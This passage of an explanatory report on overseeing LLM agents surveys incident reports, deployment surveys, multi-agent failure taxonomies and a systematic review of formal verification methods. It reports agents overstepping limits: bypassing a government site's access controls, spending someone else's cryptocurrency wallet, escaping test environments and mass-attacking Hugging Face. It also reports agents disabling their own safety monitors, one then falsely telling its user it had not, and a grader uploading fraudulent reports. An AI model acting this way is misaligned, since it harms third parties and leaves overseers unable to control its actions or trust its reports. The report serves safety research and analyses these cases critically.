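After the break-in, OpenAI set up a page of reports on misbehaving agents. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October 2026. The cases date from January to 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. It added four cases that week, all from June, and had not noticed three of them until August or September.

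In one of the two cases that OpenAI rated critical, an agent on a research task bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. It repeatedly questioned in its reasoning whether this was ethical. The automated grader marked some of its responses correct and others incorrect, and did not consistently flag the unauthorised access. Such grading can reinforce this behaviour during training. In another case, a model used someone else's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something its task needed, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". In the case of 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

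ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's 20 October account of two cases in which agents weakened its safety monitoring. Someone had told the first agent not to send messages while it searched a chat history. Later, during a repair, the agent treated that instruction as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The second agent had to move a program to a new system and match a reference version. It removed the program's link to the monitor, then told the user that it had not.

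Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that an agent might disable its monitor so that it could cheat unseen. The behavior in OpenAI's account seems less deliberate, since both agents considered keeping the safeguards and then read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. The company says this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation. Persistence alone is a less likely explanation for the false denial. Whatever the cause, a monitor protects against an agent only if the agent cannot edit the monitor, and a record of the agent's changes is better evidence than the agent's own report.

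These are case reports, and OpenAI decided which to publish. It left out at least one large incident. Outside researchers documented that OpenAI's agents had made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki since mid-May. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had not disclosed this because the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI also said neither it nor the industry has a standard for reporting such behaviour.

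The list leaves out similar cases, which suits its purpose of illustrating kinds of misbehaviour but means it can't show how common each kind is. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has had incidents. It disclosed that its models had left their test environments and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, Calcalist reports.

METR's own collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has the same difficulty. It includes 24 incidents from public documents, and 21 of them come from Anthropic's reports on its own models. That share reflects how much Anthropic publishes more than how often its agents misbehave, so ranking companies by number of incidents would penalise the most open one.

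### Agents in ordinary use

The agents in these cases were mostly in training or under test, and some could run for days. Companies' agents usually have much less freedom. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 306 practitioners and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. Fourteen of those teams had agents in full use and six were running pilots. Of the agents in production, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on people to evaluate their work. Developers reported reliability as their biggest difficulty.

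Most of these developers therefore handled the oversight problem by keeping runs short enough for a person to follow. This requires no formal specification, but it limits how much work an agent can save. The sample over-represents successful agents, since teams whose agents never worked well enough to deploy had little to describe, and many companies treat their agents as trade secrets.

Unlike surveys, usage logs don't depend on who chooses to respond. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) used sessions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and about a million tool calls by other companies' agents. A typical turn in Claude Code, from a user's request until the agent stopped, lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026.

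People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something looked wrong. The logs do not show how many mistakes either group missed.

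Among the tool calls by other companies' agents, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Anthropic used Claude to classify the calls and could not see their full context, so some classifications may be wrong. The figures also cover only Anthropic's customers at the start of 2026, when models were considerably weaker than they are now.

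Developers publish little about how they test their agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 widely used systems in six categories, including evaluation and safety. For 25 of them, the developers had published no results from internal safety tests, and for 23 there was no information about third-party testing. Only four of the 13 most autonomous agents had published safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than the underlying model. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, but customers cannot check.

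The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), had similarly found that developers generally gave ample information about what their agents could do but limited information about safety.

### How teams of agents fail

Some systems divide a job among several agents, such as one that plans, one that writes code and one that reviews it. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) classifies the failures of such systems. The researchers studied recorded runs on set tasks rather than everyday work, but they based their categories on the failures they saw instead of starting with a theory.

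They identified 14 kinds of failure in three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the shares from an analysis of more than 200 traces across seven frameworks:

| Group | Share of failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 41.77% | An agent disregards the role it was given |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | An agent ignores what another has told it |
| Task verification | 21.30% | Nobody checks the result, or the check is too weak |

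The researchers traced the last group to missing or weak checks, although it also includes runs that ended too early. In one example, the reviewing agent confirmed that the chess program its team had written would run, but did not test whether the program followed the rules of chess.

Verification problems account for 21% of the failures, not of the runs. If developers fixed every failure of coordination between agents and changed nothing else, that share would rise to 34%. The 21% may also understate how many failures better checking could catch, because the classification counts each failure under its origin. A good final check might have caught many failures that began with a vague instruction or an ignored message.

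The shares have also shifted as the collection grew. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes a version with 1,642 traces labelled by a language model, and *Maat* (2026) omits the frequencies of individual failures because they differ between revisions. The three groups are therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

Cemri and colleagues concluded that better models alone would not remove all these failures, arguing that even capable people fail in a badly organised company. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes this conclusion in support of its own design. The argument is plausible, and the Hugging Face agents provide some evidence for it, since they sometimes duplicated work and fell into conflict. But the traces came from models of 2025 or earlier, so they cannot show how many of the failures a stronger model would avoid.

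The categories also depend on how the team works. In the systems that Cemri and colleagues studied, the agents shared a workspace and a coordinating program. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) considers agents that work for different people and keep their information private, as agents from different companies do when they buy and sell. Some of the original failures, such as losing a shared conversation history, cannot happen in these teams, but there are new ones, such as an agent never discovering that another could have done part of the job.

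### Why the cases give no failure rates

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of runs in which they could have happened. Published cases usually don't include the number of runs, so OpenAI's 19 cases could be out of a few thousand comparable runs or many millions.

Even the Hugging Face incident, with its unusually complete records, doesn't provide a single attack rate. METR could say only that OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents. The 700 attackers would be 3.5% of 20,000 agents, but under 1% of 90,000. About 58% of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board took part in the attack, as did over 90% of the 533 that were active during it and had been on the board for at least four hours before it began. None of these figures measures the chance that an agent with a task it could complete and no message board would attack anyone.

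The 700 were not independent either, because they read the same messages and many joined within a few hours of one discovery. Statistically, this was closer to one event than to 700, so the arithmetic for clean test runs in an earlier section does not apply here.

The count of failures is also incomplete because it includes only those that somebody found. OpenAI took months to notice some of its cases, and outsiders found others. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the agents had reached 12 more websites than previously known. A company that searches its logs more thoroughly will report more incidents, so a rising count can mean better detection, more agents in use or worse behaviour.

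METR has called on companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers investigate the most serious. To calculate a failure rate, a company would also have to record how many runs of each kind it made, define failure in advance, and have people examine a random sample of runs where nobody had noticed a problem. Examining these runs takes a lot of work when a single transcript is millions of tokens long, but without it the company cannot estimate how many failures the automatic search has missed.

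## Literature reviews and the research communities behind them

Most of the evidence so far comes from single experiments and incidents. A systematic review uses a stated method to gather the studies on a question, so that readers can see how the results fit together. The 2018 review of 231 studies covered programmed agents. In August 2026, Dantas and colleagues released a review, which they later revised, of the work on stating, checking and enforcing rules for LLM agents.

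### How the review chose its studies

Between 20 and 29 May 2026, one reviewer searched six databases with eight search phrases and found 71 different papers. The reviewer rejected 24 after reading the title and abstract, often because they involved no language model or no plan. The reviewer rejected nine more after reading the full text. The remaining 38 date from 2022 to 2026.

Of these 38 studies, 15 deal mainly with verification, ten with enforcement and eight with specification, with one paper counted in two groups. The other six are background works that neither propose nor test a way to check an agent. One of them introduced chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers rated the risk of bias low in only six studies, moderate in 14 and high in 12, and found nothing to rate in the rest.

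The review also compares six systems that check agents' actions or plans. Only AgentSpec's developers had published how much delay each check adds, and none of the 38 studies measured how much longer whole tasks took.

### The evidence grades

Dantas and colleagues graded the evidence for nine claims from these studies using GRADE, a system from medical research. A grade describes how close a reported figure probably is to what larger and better studies would find. "High" means it is close, "moderate" that it is probably close, "low" that it may be quite different, and "very low" that it is probably quite different. Each claim started at high and lost one level for each of these faults in its evidence: weaknesses in the study, conflicting results, tests in a narrow or artificial setting, and too little data.

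| Claim | Evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| No agent scores above 60% on a broad safety benchmark | 16 agents, 2,000 tests | Moderate |
| Models write grammatical temporal-logic formulas over 90% of the time | Four studies | Moderate |
| Models' planning problems have the right meaning 24.8% to 34.2% of the time | One benchmark | Very low |
| Runtime monitors achieve full compliance in closed domains | Two studies | Very low |
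| Graph checks find structural faults in under a second | One study, 18 workflows | Very low |
| A probabilistic monitor warns up to 15.84 seconds before a violation, without false alarms | One study | Very low |
| Enforcement lowers the safe success rate | One study | Very low |
| A model's criticism of its own plans improves them by about 20% | One study | Very low |
| A tool for the verifier Dafny completes 86% of proofs on a benchmark | One study | Very low |

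A claim with a very low grade may still be true, but the grade was a good warning about the planning figures, which newer models have since far surpassed.

The two moderate grades are less useful than they look. One concerns only grammar, not meaning. The other is based on a single 2024 preprint, so it has little bearing on current agents. GRADE's guidelines start observational studies at low instead of high. Dantas and colleagues offer this stricter rule as an alternative, and under it no claim would be graded above low.

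The claim about safe success is also badly worded. Its only evidence is *The Verifier Tax*, in which checking helped little but did not reduce safe success.

Dantas and colleagues also conclude that no method is at once sound, complete, able to handle large systems, faithful to what people meant and compatible with useful agents. This limit is partly unavoidable, because no checker can give a correct yes or no for every possible agent.

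### Ten open problems

The review ends with ten open problems, which fit into the seven problems as follows.

| Problem | Open problems in the review |
|---|---|
| Specification | Translating rules without changing their meaning; producing rules for many fields of use; stating rules as probabilities; stopping agents from getting round rules about single actions |
| Environment | Checking plans that an agent forms during a run; finding a safe new plan after a block |
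| Scale | Checking plans with hundreds of actions, when verified systems handle 5 to 30 |
| Test coverage | Agreeing on a benchmark that measures safe success, delay and the share of rules a method can express |
| Oversight | None |
| Many agents | Checking behaviour that appears only when agents interact |
| Untrusted text | Protecting the checking systems themselves from attack |

Oversight is missing, probably because of how the reviewer searched. All eight search phrases concern formal methods, runtime verification or particular enforcement systems, and none mentions debate or human supervision. The 38 studies also omit CaMeL and FIDES, two designs from 2025 that limit what planted text can make an agent do. The list is a good guide to what formal methods researchers find difficult, but it covers the other problems poorly.

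Dantas and colleagues suggest an explanation for the trouble that agents have after a block, but none of the 38 studies tests it. A language model may rarely have seen a blocked action in training, so each block puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it is more likely to make another mistake. According to imitation learning theory, the number of mistakes can then grow with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run could quadruple the mistakes. Agent-C's results count against this as a general rule, because its agents broke no rules and completed more tasks even though it blocked their forbidden calls.

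### What an agreement of 0.81 means

Because one person had selected the studies, three of the four authors checked the selection in September 2026. They repeated the searches, which this time returned 37 papers, and each judged every title and abstract. Two of the three had taken no part in the original selection. All three agreed on 32 of the 37 papers.

They report this as a kappa of 0.81. Kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. On average, two screeners agreed on 91% of the papers. Each accepted roughly 60% of them, and two people accepting papers at random at that rate would agree about 53% of the time. Kappa is therefore (0.91 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53), or 0.81. With only 37 papers, the true value could plausibly be from 0.63 to 0.96.

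According to the figure, three colleagues applied the same rules to the same titles in much the same way, but their agreement doesn't establish that the review contains the right papers. All three rejected three papers that the review includes, among them nl2spec, because the papers are about translating English into temporal logic and don't involve an agent. The original reviewer had thus reversed three earlier decisions. These three papers provide most of the evidence for the moderate grade on grammatical formulas.

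Kappa also can't measure how many eligible studies a search misses. The repeat turned up ten that the review had missed, plus one that came out too late to be included. The review had included only half of the 20 papers that existed by May and that all three screeners accepted. It had missed Koohestani's AgentGuard even though one of the search phrases contained the name "AgentGuard".

This overlap would suggest that the review found about half of the eligible studies if the two searches had been independent. But both used the same phrases and probably missed some of the same studies, so the true share may be lower. The repeat search also returned only 13 of the original 38 studies. The reasons are hard to trace because the reviewer did not keep the list of papers from the first search. Dantas and colleagues disclose all of this. Their review is useful for finding methods, but not for estimating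 how common each method is.

### Six communities

According to the venues the review lists, seven of its 23 peer-reviewed studies appeared at the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR, six at software-engineering conferences or their workshops, and three at events on formal methods and programming languages. None came from a security conference or from AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems. These counts give a rough picture of where this work appears, and different search phrases might have changed them considerably.

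The table below generalises about six communities, and many researchers belong to more than one.

| Community | Typical venues | Idea of success | Tends to overlook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | CAV, POPL | A proof or a counterexample | Whether the rule is the one people wanted |
| Multi-agent systems | AAMAS and its journal | Agents that coordinate predictably | Agents without explicit beliefs or goals |
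| Machine learning | NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR | A better average score | Rare failures, and rules broken on the way |
| Security | USENIX Security, ACM CCS | Attacks that no longer work | Mistakes that need no attacker |
| Software engineering | ICSE, ASE, FSE | A practical tool that catches faults | Attackers who adapt to the tool |
| Alignment | Preprints, reports by companies and institutes | Confidence that a system does what people want | The exact rules of a particular business |

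Dantas and colleagues describe formal methods, alignment and security as traditions that rarely engage with one another. They say security researchers mostly measure how often attacks succeed, and give the example of Meta's LlamaFirewall, which cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo by 90%, to 1.75%. A formal methods researcher would want a guarantee. But Dantas and colleagues base their description of security research on a single system, and CaMeL and FIDES use ideas from computer security to provide guarantees.

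People who work on cars, drones and robots have noticed a similar separation. *LLM-Guided Synthesis, Testing, and Verification of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zheng, Baruah and Thompson, 2026) reports on a meeting in Japan that brought several of these communities together because their efforts "remain fragmented". One speaker pointed out that formal methods usually give a definite answer about ordinary software, while large models need statistical guarantees.

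Some work now spans more than one of these research communities. Kekatos and colleagues presented their study of runtime rules at a security workshop in November 2026. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (2025), one of the ten studies that the review missed, proposes that language models should help with runtime monitoring as well as being monitored.

The anonymous position paper *Trustworthy AI Agents Require the Integration of Large Language Models and Formal Methods* argues that language models and formal methods can make up for each other's weaknesses. It concedes that formal methods require scarce expertise and often can't handle large systems. In its example, GPT-4o wrote a formal model of a car's locks that allowed the driver to lock the key inside. A model checker found a sequence of steps that led to this error, and GPT-4o used that sequence to correct the design. The example worked because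 everyone agrees that the key should not end up in a locked car, but a refund policy rarely has such an obvious test.

### Whether LLM research has ignored earlier work on agents

Multi-agent researchers have complained most loudly about the separation. In *Agentic AI and Multiagentic*, Botti (2025) argues that "agentic AI" is largely a new name for an old subject. Researchers issued standards for messages between agents from 1996, and three earlier meetings merged to form the AAMAS conference in 2002. In a discussion published by AIhub (2025), Sarit Kraus described a recent paper that had reinvented Contract Nets, a method from 1980 in which one agent announces a task, others bid for it, and the announcing agent awards a contract.

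*Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2025), a machine-learning conference paper, makes the most detailed version of the complaint. Its search for research on LLM agents that act at the same time without waiting for one another found 22 works from 2022 to 2025, while a public list of papers on LLM agents had more than 1,400 entries. The two figures come from different searches, so they don't give an exact share. The shortage of research still matters for verification, because an agent that receives new data before it has finished with the old can make mistakes that never occur when agents take turns. The paper also examined more than 60 papers that mention emergent behaviour, meaning behaviour that appears only when agents interact, and found that only a few defined a way to measure it.

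Developers of LLM systems have partly confirmed the complaint. *Nexus* (2025), which presents a framework for teams of LLM agents, acknowledges that recent work developed largely in parallel with traditional multi-agent research, or even independently of it. Traditional multi-agent researchers accept some of the blame. Dignum and Dignum (2025), in *Agentifying Agentic AI*, admit that the community "failed to communicate and leverage their own work", and *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) concedes that some of the community's software tools have fallen behind current engineering standards.

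Dignum and Dignum list ten established ideas, such as reputation and voting, and judge six of them absent from LLM systems and four present only in a weak form. To show what a formal message language could add, they give the example of someone who wants to avoid a visitor. That person's agent asks the host's agent when the visitor will arrive. The host's agent should answer only if it already knows, because asking the visitor would give the plan away. Older message languages have separate requests for "tell me if you know" and "find out", but an agent may confuse the two when the request is in ordinary English.

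In the AIhub discussion, Tom Dietterich said instead that most so-called agentic systems are ordinary programs that call a language model several times and have no more autonomy than other programs. La Malfa and colleagues discuss a related objection, that a central program that assigns tasks is enough for most practical uses. If so, developers need software engineering more than theories of negotiation. This seems right for many company systems, but not for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, which found their own way to communicate.

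There is good evidence that LLM researchers overlooked earlier work, but much weaker evidence that this made their agents worse. Poor coordination accounts for over a third of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified, but this doesn't show that a protocol from the 1990s would have prevented those failures. A more convincing test would give the same team of agents the same tasks, once with free-text messages and once with a formal message language.

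Not all multi-agent researchers see the newcomers as a problem. In the abstract of his AAMAS keynote, *Rethinking Multi-agent Systems in the Era of LLMs*, Wooldridge (2026) writes that language models have given "new life to our old dream" of expert programs that cooperate. He also co-authored La Malfa and colleagues' critique.

### What multi-agent research offers

In another AAMAS paper, *No future for LLM-based agents without Formal Dialogue Verification*, Nieves, Brännström and Guerrero (2026) propose checking what an LLM agent asserts in conversation, because the agent lacks the explicit beliefs that could be checked in older agents. A program turns each assertion into a logical rule, adds the rules of the dialogue and the required behaviour, and looks for a contradiction.

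Suppose an agent tells a customer that a late parcel counts as lost, and later that the shop refunds lost parcels. Together, these statements imply a refund for every late parcel. If the policy says that lateness alone does not qualify for a refund, the program finds a contradiction, even though neither statement breaks the policy by itself.

Nieves and colleagues report no experiments, and they acknowledge that reliably translating free text into logic remains a major challenge. This is the specification problem again, except that every conversation would need translating, not just the policy. A contradiction may also mean that the policy was too strict. The method checks only what an agent asserts, so an agent could describe the refund policy perfectly and still send the money to the wrong person. Runtime monitors on tool calls have prevented violations without a record of beliefs, so the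 paper's title is too strong.

Dantas and colleagues summarise the older field's mathematical results on how hard it is to check several agents together. Five agents, each with 100 states, have 10 billion joint states. Researchers can also check what a group of agents can guarantee, such as whether a buyer's agent and a bank's agent can together prevent a double payment whatever the seller's agent does. If every agent can see the complete state, a program can do basic checks of this kind in time that grows moderately with the number of joint states.

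If each agent sees only part of the state and remembers everything it has seen, no algorithm can answer all such questions. LLM agents do see only part of the state, since they don't normally see one another's reasoning. A fixed limit on their memory would make the questions answerable in principle, though often only with a great deal of computation. The two studies of multi-agent systems in the review avoid the difficulty by treating all the agents as a single machine, so they can't show what one agent could achieve against the others.

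### Funding and the role of companies

Public programmes have paid for part of this research. Assured Autonomy, which the US defence research agency DARPA started in 2017, supported work on vehicles and other physical systems with learned components. ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is a more recent example. Dantas and colleagues had UK public grants for their review but did not record who funded the 38 studies it covers. Readers therefore can't use the review to compare public and company funding or to check whether funding affected the studies' results.

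The review also leaves out companies' private systems, such as OpenAI's internal safety infrastructure. University researchers can prove theorems and build monitors without a company's help, but they usually can't inspect a commercial agent's logs or rerun a model that its developer has withdrawn. Even METR's investigators depended on OpenAI for access to the Hugging Face transcripts.
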